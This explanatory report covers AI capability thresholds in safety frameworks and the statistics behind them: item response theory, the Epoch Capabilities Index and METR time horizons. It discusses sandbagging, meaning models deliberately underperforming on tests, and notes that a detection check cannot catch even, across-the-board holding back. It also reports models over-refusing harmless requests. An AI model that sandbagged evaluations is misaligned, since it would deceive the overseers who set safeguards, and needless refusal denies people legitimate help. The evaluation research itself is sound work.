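# Reading AI capability thresholds from several imperfect tests

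## Capability thresholds and the tests that stand in for them

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI model's developer or a regulator requires added safeguards or a halt. Thresholds cover abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks, or speeding up AI research. Developers publish their thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to setting out the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable unless mitigated.

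Nobody can measure most of these abilities directly. Developers judge whether a model has reached a threshold through a chain of inferences from a set of test scores.

### Compute, risk and capability

The easiest threshold to apply is based on compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps) as posing systemic risk, and puts stricter duties on their providers. A developer can count training compute exactly and forecast it early. But compute is a poor guide to danger, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using it only as a first filter. The Frontier Model Forum warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a compute threshold can miss a small model with harmful abilities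 while giving evaluators too many large models that have only harmless ones. The Forum is an industry body whose members have an interest in the matter, but its point is hard to dispute because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability.

A risk threshold limits the harm itself, as a combination of likelihood and severity. Other industries have used them for decades. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI risk threshold might require that releasing a model not raise the probability of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points.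 This is the most principled of the three lines and the hardest to use. Aviation regulators have long records of failures whose causes they understand. No such record exists for advanced AI, and some important failures may be of kinds no one has seen yet.

Capability thresholds fall in between and have become the usual choice. Koessler and colleagues propose that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to work out which abilities would exceed that level, and base day-to-day decisions on those abilities. But the same ability creates different amounts of risk depending on who can reach the model and what safeguards surround it, so a capability threshold can serve as a trigger for action but gives little indication of how much harm to expect.

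### The wording of company thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High when it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI has also said more concretely that a model at this level can write working remote attacks on well-defended systems using flaws unknown to the systems' makers, or can give meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions.

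Google DeepMind's cyber threshold applies when a model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift means how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) classes OpenAI's threshold as capability-based, because it depends on what the model can do, and Google DeepMind's as outcome-based, because it depends on the extra harm that would follow. The same model can therefore be past OpenAI's threshold and short of Google DeepMind's, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

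Anthropic has no cyber threshold to compare with these two. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company dropped the category from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, after an earlier version had left the exact threshold open. Its threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, meaning weapons of a kind already known, is of a type that several developers share. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes this type as significant help to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" in creating and deploying such weapons. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry also requires the help to be meaningful relative to the tools available in 2021.

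These texts change. Google DeepMind's wording dates from September 2025, and Anterola and colleagues still treated it as current in July 2026. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it rated a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

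None of the three thresholds contains a number, so whoever picks the tests and decides what score counts also decides what "sufficient", "significant" and "reasonably hardened" mean. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 revision, complains that OpenAI's framework sets thresholds but contains almost nothing on the evaluations. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI does outline its biology tests, which cover five stages from ideation to release of an agent, though it gives no scores.

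### Why developers measure something else

The target quantity is what a threshold is about, such as how much a model helps a novice attacker. Measuring it directly would mean having novices attempt the attack, half of them with the model and half without. No one can run that experiment for a biological weapon, because a successful attempt would itself be a disaster. Researchers can instead have novices carry out a harmless sequence of laboratory steps that resembles the dangerous one. The Forum calls this a threat simulation, and of the common methods it comes closest to measuring the target quantity.

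Such a study is also slow and expensive, and it needs many participants when success is rare. Suppose that 1% of novices complete the sequence unaided and 3% complete it with the model, so the model triples their success rate. A study would need roughly 760 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI releases models too often to wait for such a study each time, and it cites this pace as a reason for relying on automated tests.

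Some target quantities can only be measured in the future. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical for self-improvement is progress of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. Anyone who waits to observe it will learn months late that the model has crossed the threshold.

So developers use proxy evaluations, or proxies, which are tests whose scores stand in for the target quantity. Proxies range from banks of exam questions that a computer marks in hours to long sessions with human experts. Some test a single bottleneck, a skill that specialists believe holds most attackers back. Others only compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. OpenAI calls its automated tests "proxies" and sets an "indicative threshold" on each, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the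 model may have reached the actual capability threshold. Slower studies then check the automated results.

### From score to decision

The law in much of the United States limits drivers' blood alcohol to 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, but a police breath test measures alcohol in the breath. The device converts its reading to a blood level by assuming that a given volume of blood holds as much alcohol as 2,100 times that volume of breath. An AI capability threshold likewise needs a test and an assumption that links the test's results to the capability.

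| Link | Breath test | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Alcohol in a sample of breath | Steps that a model completes in a simulated attack on a company network |
| Common scale | One unit for readings from every make of device | One scale of ability for many models and several tests |
| Target quantity | Alcohol in the blood | How far the model removes the limits on real attacks |
| Cut-off | 0.08 | The score at which the developer treats the threshold as reached |
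| Decision | Charge the driver or not | Release, add safeguards, test further or halt |

The breath test has a large advantage because its conversion rests on many paired measurements of blood and breath from the same person. For most AI thresholds, researchers have test results but no measurements of the real-world capability to pair them with. Anterola and colleagues take their evidence of cyber ability from a 32-step simulated attack of the kind in the table. They call it the best public proxy available but say it does not directly estimate success in real crime. Researchers often rely on expert opinion to get from the test result to such an estimate.

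Different tests lack a common scale, so a score of 60% on one and 40% on another cannot be compared directly. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, offers one solution. Another is to choose a single measure that applies to every model. OpenAI's leaders propose perplexity for this role, alongside other evaluations, in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text; lower is better. It has the advantage of changing smoothly as models improve. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.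 The second limitation is more serious, because much of the recent progress has come from reasoning.

Three statistical ideas recur along the chain. The logistic curve is an S-shaped curve that turns the gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty into a probability of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the ability, b is the difficulty, and a sets how steep the curve is. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. With a set to 1, the success rate is 73% when ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, 88% by two units, 95% by three and 98% by four. Because the curve flattens, a large gain in ability near the top of a test raises the score by only a point or two. The test is then saturated, meaning it no longer separates strong models from stronger ones.

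A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 50% to 70%. The 95% means that if the test were repeated many times with fresh questions, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate. With 400 questions and the same success rate, the interval narrows to about 55% to 65%. However many questions there are, the interval doesn't account for the error that arises if the questions have little to do with the target quantity.

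Correlation describes how closely two measures move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. High correlations reassure people more than they should. If two tests correlate at 0.9 across a set of models, a straight-line prediction of one from the other still leaves scatter about 44% as wide as the original spread. The correlation also depends on which models are in the set. Nearly any two tests will correlate across a mix of weak old models and strong new ones, because models improved at everything over time, but the relation may be weak among the few models near a threshold.

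### Missed crossings, false alarms and failed tests

A breath test converts breath alcohol to blood alcohol using an average ratio, but people's true ratios vary. A driver with a ratio of 1,800 who reads 0.08 has a blood level of only about 0.069 and is charged despite being under the limit. Another driver, with a ratio of 2,400, reads 0.075 and is let go with a blood level of 0.086. Tests for AI capability thresholds can lead to both mistakes. In a false alarm, the developer treats a model as past the threshold when it is not, and adds unnecessary safeguards or delays its release. In a missed crossing, the developer releases a model without the safeguards even though it is past the threshold.

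OpenAI says that it wants tests with high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real crossings that set off an alarm. Raising one tends to lower the other. Imagine 100 models, of which 10 are truly past a threshold. A low cut-off might flag 9 of the 10 along with 18 harmless ones, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 33%. A stricter cut-off might flag 6 of the 10 and 2 harmless ones, which lowers recall to 60% and raises precision to 75%. The choice of cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error would do and on how wide a safety margin the measurement needs. No developer has 100 models with known answers, so claims about the precision and recall of a dangerous-capability test are mostly judgement.

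Passing a capability test is stronger evidence than failing one. A model that completes a difficult intrusion has shown that it can, at least under those conditions. Failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the model refused, lacked the right tools or instructions, or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tries to rule out refusals and inadequate tools or instructions by testing a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It still regards the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

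An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability before the test. A model that has it passes 70% of the time, since testers do not always bring out everything a model can do. A model without it passes 5% of the time, by luck or because the answers were in its training data. After a pass, the probability that the model has the ability rises to 93%. After a failure, it falls only to 24%, which is still far too high to treat the model as safe.

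Evaluators rule a capability in by showing that a model has it, and rule it out by showing that the model lacks it. To rule it in, they need the model to pass a hard test, though passing a proxy test doesn't show how far the skill carries over to a real attack. Ruling it out works best with an easy test that any model with the dangerous capability would almost certainly pass. Failing such a test is evidence that the model lacks the capability, provided the evaluators have excluded refusal and sandbagging. But strong models now pass the easy tests, which leaves only hard ones, and a model might fail those even if it has the capability. OpenAI was in this position with its model Astra in August 2026, when it announced only that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. By 1 September, with more evidence and further tests, it had ruled the capability in, as it explained in *Path to Astra*.

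## Putting different tests on one scale

Researchers can compare two AI models that never took the same test if other models took both tests. Suppose an old model took only test X, a new model took only test Y, and several models released in between took both. If those models scored around 80% on X and 30% on Y, then Y is the harder test, and the gap shows roughly how much harder. So if the old model scored 50% on X and the new model scored 50% on Y, the new model's result is better. By linking enough tests this way, researchers can put tests that the best models mastered years ago on the same scale as tests that today's best models still mostly fail.

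### Joining tests through shared models

Item response theory turns this reasoning into a calculation. Testers start with a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each question, or item. They estimate every test-taker's ability and every item's difficulty together, because passing a hard item counts for more, and an item is hard if able test-takers fail it. In the one-parameter version, items differ only in difficulty. The two-parameter version also lets their slopes differ. An item with a steep slope sharply separates test-takers just above its difficulty from those just below.

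Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Their formula uses the logistic curve, written here as σ:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is the benchmark's slope. The curve is shallow when the tasks range widely in difficulty and steep when they are all about equally hard, because then a model that can do one needs only a little more capability to do most of them.

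Using average scores let the researchers include many benchmarks without published answers to individual questions, but it makes the result depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves, for example, gives its questions twice the weight.

The data were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a full grid would hold. The researchers dropped any model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, produced some of the scores itself, using a consistent set-up. The others came from outside sources whose set-ups varied, so the fit can overestimate the capability of a model that was tested with a better set-up.

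To fit the formula, a computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. It also applies a small penalty to large values, because otherwise the capability estimate for a model with perfect scores on every test would grow without limit.

This procedure leaves the scale without a zero or a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, because the differences between them stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, a 2019 test of everyday reasoning, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. A model with a capability of 0 should then score 50% on WinoGrande, and a model one unit higher should score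 73%. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate, about one for every five scores. The estimated capability is 1.60 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Ho and colleagues also relate these values to the length of the tasks that models can complete, which gives the values a more concrete meaning.

The estimates barely changed when the researchers used a different benchmark as the anchor. They depended somewhat more on which benchmarks were included. When the researchers refitted the scale 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random each time, the estimated yearly gain of the best models had a median of 0.54 units and a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64.

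Estimates for the hardest tests are the least certain. On a new benchmark, most models sit on the flat bottom of the curve, where a large difference in capability hardly changes the score, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of such tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises and the only cybersecurity test among the 38, most scores were near the bottom. This is a problem for capability thresholds because a hard, specialised test like Cybench measures something much closer to a dangerous ability than WinoGrande does.

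### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, which employs three of the paper's five authors, publishes a regularly updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind employs the other two and paid for the paper, but the index belongs to Epoch AI alone. By mid-2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and had separate versions for mathematics and software engineering.

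Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index keeps the same formula but now fits it with a Bayesian calculation instead of least squares, so each model gets a range of plausible values as well as a central estimate. Two models now anchor the scale in place of WinoGrande, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between them, though the fit does not guarantee that a point means the same real gain everywhere on the scale. Because the anchors' scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and the interval around any other model describes its position relative to those two.

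The steeper a benchmark's slope, the faster its score rises with capability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is better at separating models of nearly equal capability, but it is useful over a much narrower range.

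The index also allows comparisons that no single benchmark could support. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used it to rate the models tested in 12,668 academic papers, in fields from medicine to law. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best public model at the time of testing, about half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

### Saturation and the conversion of scores

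Once two tests are on the same scale, a score on one gives an expected score on the other. The first step is to run the formula backwards to get the capability C from a score p on test X:

$$C = D_X + \frac{1}{\alpha_X}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The second step is to put that capability into the formula for test Y. In an invented example, test X has difficulty 1.0 and slope 2, and test Y has difficulty 2.5 and slope 3. A model scores 88% on X. The logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is 1.99. Dividing by X's slope gives about 1.0, and adding X's difficulty gives a capability of about 2.0. That is half a unit below Y's difficulty, so with Y's slope of 3, the model's expected score on Y is about 18%.

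| Score on X | Capability | Expected score on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2.00 | 18% |
| 97% | 2.74 | 67% |
| 98% | 2.95 | 79% |
| 99% | 3.30 | 92% |

The conversion from X to Y becomes unreliable near the top of X. An increase from 97% to 99% on X converts to an increase of about 25 percentage points on Y. If X has 200 questions, that is a difference of four answers. A model that gets 196 of them right has a 95% confidence interval from about 95.0% to 99.2%, which converts to between 48% and 94% on Y. A developer couldn't tell from this result whether the model was above or below a cut-off of 70% on Y. At 88% on X, the interval runs from about 83% to 92% and converts to between 10% and 29% on Y, which is wide but still clearly below the cut-off.

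Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, give the standard formula for how much a question reveals about ability. With slope a and a probability P of success, the information is

$$I = a^2\,P\,(1-P)$$

The product P(1−P) is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.02 when it succeeds 98% of the time. A tester would therefore need about 13 times as many questions at a 98% success rate as at 50% to measure capability equally well.

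Adding questions does not help if the answer key contains mistakes. Suppose 2% of X's official answers are wrong. A model far too good for the test will then score about 98%, and the formula will give a capability of 2.95 whether the true value is 3 or 6.

Converting a nearly perfect score also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, which the data do not determine. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well (an R² of 0.87, against 0.86 for the curve; R² is the share of the variation in scores that a formula accounts for). The two shapes give similar answers in the middle of a test but different ones near the ends. If straight lines with the same slope at the midpoint replace both invented curves, scores of 97% to 99% on X convert to only 8% to 11% on Y. Lines fitted to real scores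 would probably be shallower, so this example exaggerates the difference.

Epoch AI guards against this by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The rule makes sense, but a very strong new model may have no index value until someone builds enough tests that are hard for it.

### Evidence for and against a single ability

The formula gives each model a single capability score, so it implies that a model expected to beat another at mathematics should also be expected to beat it at coding, image tasks and everything else on the list. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue but keep the assumption because it is simple. How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the resulting errors.

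The average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Even an R² of 0.81, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9, leaves a good deal of scatter. Predictions this accurate can separate one generation of models from the next, but they cannot show whether a model is just above or just below a cut-off. The errors also vary partly by the laboratory that made the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, the Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

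*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found similarly mixed results in a much larger sample. It analysed more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models. It compared several possible structures of ability, including a single general ability and a general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark. Each structure was scored by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. On answers not used in the fitting, the single ability reached 0.90 and the combined structure 0.95. The general ability was strong and stable, but the paper concluded that it could not account for the results alone.

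Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by estimated general ability, after adjusting for model size, tuning and who had submitted them. The overall order stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.86 between the old and new rankings. But only one of the models in the top 1% remained there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. Thresholds mostly concern models at the very top, where the ranking was least reliable. Some of that instability may be specific to this leaderboard, since many of its entries are modified versions of the same few base models.

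In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked at whether tests measure what their makers claim. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that were saturated or too sensitive to answer format, and grouped the remaining 48 by concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. If the labels are right, two reasoning tests should rank models similarly, and more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test would.

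The capability tests passed the first check and failed the second. Rankings from tests of different concepts agreed about as well as rankings from tests of the same concept. The researchers also fitted the answers to individual questions on pairs of tests, using either one shared ability or a separate ability for each test. Separate abilities improved the AUC by only 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning tests.

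This is weaker evidence for putting capability tests on one scale than it first appears. The models ranged from tiny to very large, which by itself raises the correlations. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which may hide real differences between skills. They also left out multi-turn tasks, so the study contains nothing like a long simulated attack. Their question-level analysis used one-parameter item response theory, which assumes equal slopes across questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested that assumption on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all of them.

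How a test is marked also affects its results. In one analysis by Desai and colleagues, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The effect was largest for tests in which another language model grades free-form answers. A common scale built from such tests may partly measure how well a model's style suits the grader.

Labels can also mislead. BBQ, often the only test of social bias that companies report for a new model, asks questions about short scenes, and sometimes the right answer is that the text doesn't say. Both biased models and models that reason badly get these questions wrong. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on the reasoning tests than to their rankings on the other bias tests.

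A single scale does not work for safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied a two-parameter item response model to 192 models' answers on eight of these benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the differences in ability between models, while three factors explained 77%. The researchers interpreted the three as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context, though one variant of their statistical check supported two factors. Either way, an average of all eight scores would hide that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and that strictness had almost no relation to truthfulness.

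The result is an argument against using one overall safety score to decide whether a model past a capability threshold has adequate safeguards. It doesn't count against the Epoch Capabilities Index, because these benchmarks measure how a model tends to behave, whereas a capability threshold concerns what it can do.

Item response theory is still useful within a single safety test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate the full score on several of the benchmarks from about ten questions by choosing each question based on the model's earlier answers. They could also look for suspicious patterns, such as a model failing easy questions but passing hard ones. To test this, they instructed models to behave differently on only some questions. The check caught at least 80% of these cases when set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. It cannot catch a model that holds back evenly on every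 question, because that model's answers look like those of an honest model with a different level of ability.

### Capability as expected accuracy

Item response theory treats capability as a hidden quantity that produces the scores. The older classical test theory assumes no such quantity and defines a model's capability as the share of tasks it would get right on average, over a specified population of tasks. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that nearly every published benchmark score assumes the classical definition, usually without stating it, while researchers who use item response theory have adopted a different one. They do not declare either correct, but they want evaluators to state which one they are using and why, because the two can lead to different conclusions from the same answers.

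In an invented example, a test has 100 questions of equal difficulty, set at 0. Half are steep, with a slope of 2, and half are shallow, with a slope of 0.5. Model P gets 40 steep and 10 shallow questions right, while model Q gets 10 steep and 40 shallow, so both have an accuracy of 50%. In the two-parameter version, a steep question counts four times as much as a shallow one, because success on it depends more closely on ability. The best estimate of ability is therefore about 0.45 for P and −0.45 for Q, which puts only P over a threshold of 0. If the tester assumes equal slopes, both models get the same estimate.

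The two definitions often agree. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models and found broadly the same rankings under both. But one model was equally accurate on two tasks and had clearly lower ability on one of them, because that task's questions were easier.

A threshold based on a hidden scale might be an index value of 160, which has meaning only in relation to the tests and anchors behind the index. A threshold based on expected accuracy might be that a model breaks into 30% of company networks of a specified kind, within a given time and budget. This second threshold is easy to understand, and testers can check it without assuming that all skills lie along one line. Saturation also matters less. If the tasks on the test are the ones of concern, a model that succeeds at 97% of them and one that succeeds at 99% are both far past the threshold, and the gap between them matters only for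 predicting results on harder tasks.

The hard part is defining the population of tasks. Suppose a model completes 95% of easy attack steps and 20% of hard ones. Its expected accuracy is 80% if four-fifths of the population are easy steps, but 57.5% if half are. The same model would therefore cross a 70% threshold with the first mix but not with the second. Nobody has a complete list of real attacks from which to draw a fair sample, so someone has to choose the mix and defend the choice. Jo and Wilson add that the wording of a task can systematically change a model's performance, while most benchmarks contain only one wording of each question. The population therefore also has to cover the different ways people might word the task.

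A common scale can still help a developer who defines the threshold as expected accuracy. Epoch AI converts index values back into expected scores on individual benchmarks. Similarly, a developer could use a new model's index value to estimate how it would do on a set of cyber tasks before running them. The estimate would be rough, given how much actual scores differ from the fitted ones. It would also require results on those tasks from enough earlier models, including some that succeeded fairly often. The estimate would be most useful for deciding when to run the tasks.

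## Converting a test score into human task time

GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and Claude Opus 4 has 2.26, but these numbers mean little to a regulator who wants to know what the models can do. Researchers can make such a scale meaningful by tying it to a quantity that people can measure without any AI model. Reading tests have done this for years. The Lexile Framework, for example, places pupils and books on one scale, so a pupil's score can be used to find books the pupil can probably read. For AI models, the best-known quantity of this kind is the time a human needs to do a task.

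### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program marks the result as a pass or a fail.

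METR needs a human time for every task. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. If METR has no reliable human time, it usually uses an expert's estimate, most often for long tasks. When it introduced the current suite in January, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

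Each model then attempts every task about six to eight times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. A task in a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that one kind of problem does not dominate the fit. Setting P to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

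$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. In March, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model it had measured, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The model's 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. A threshold such as "a horizon of eight hours" must therefore also state a success rate.

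A two-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour a model can replace, not how long it can work alone, as METR (2026) stressed in a note on common misreadings. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model whose horizon is below a threshold may therefore complete some longer tasks every time.

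### Errors in the horizon itself

METR calculates its confidence intervals by drawing new samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refitting the curve each time. The intervals often run from half the estimate to double it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the January estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

A few tasks can change the result substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose text and solutions are public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is just due to the small number of tasks at that length.

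The intervals don't account for error in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The largest values in a set of noisy measurements are usually overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels suggest, and the strongest models' 50% horizons are probably too high. METR's rough correction lowers these horizons by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

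The logistic curve distorts time horizons when models fail tasks that take a person only seconds or minutes. These occasional failures flatten the fitted curve, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task time. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

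Researchers often have only a test's overall score, not results from individual tasks. For these cases, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) assumes the average slope from METR's original suite, then finds the horizon at which the predicted average score equals the real one. METR warns of large errors when the horizon is far from the test's median task length. On a nearly saturated test, the assumed slope largely determines the estimate. If every task takes a person one hour, a model that scores 50% has a horizon of one hour whatever the slope, but a model that scores 95% has a horizon of about 26 hours if the slope is 0.9 and about 135 hours if it is 0.6.

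### From a capability score to minutes

Ho and colleagues wanted a conversion that would work for models METR had never tested. They took the models that had both a capability on their scale and a horizon from METR, fitted a straight line from capability C to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and used the rest as a check. The result was

$$\text{horizon} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

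The formula gives task time in minutes. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, it gives 3.8, and METR's estimates for that model are 5.4 and 3.5 minutes. The researchers' own forecast also points to minutes. They expected a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028 and converted it to a horizon of 17 weeks. For 4.4, the formula gives about 115,000 minutes, or 11 weeks of 24-hour days. A capability of 4.5 gives 17 weeks, so rounding could explain the gap. If the unit were seconds, 115,000 would be less than two days, and if it were hours, 13 years. In 40-hour working weeks, 115,000 minutes is most of a year, so a threshold based on the forecast has to specify which kind of week it uses.

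The table compares the formula with METR's measurements. Ho and colleagues fitted their line to METR's earlier results, before METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with the current 228 in January 2026.

| Model | Capability | Formula (minutes) | METR, 170 tasks | METR, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
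| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

The formula gives 181 minutes for GPT-5, which is between METR's two values. For Claude Opus 4, it gives half of METR's old value and less than half of the new one, below METR's 95% interval on both suites. Its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also too low. The Claude estimates are probably low because these models are strong at coding and METR's tasks are mostly about software. A model from a developer that specialises in coding could therefore pass a software threshold well before the conversion from a general index showed it.

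Because the formula is exponential, a small error in capability produces a large error in the time horizon. Raising C by 0.1 multiplies the horizon by e^0.369, an increase of about 45%, while lowering it by 0.1 reduces the horizon by 31%. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the ten strongest models were all within about 0.2 units of each other, which corresponds to a factor of two in horizon. According to Epoch AI, a doubling of the horizon took roughly 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when the index launched. The 20 points between its two anchor models would then correspond to four doublings, or a factor of 16.

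The line had an R² of 0.85. If the horizons in a set of models have a standard deviation of a factor of four, predictions with this R² would typically be off by a factor of about 1.7, and about one model in twenty would be off by more than a factor of three. The R² is itself uncertain, because only about two dozen models had both measurements and the check used about ten of them.

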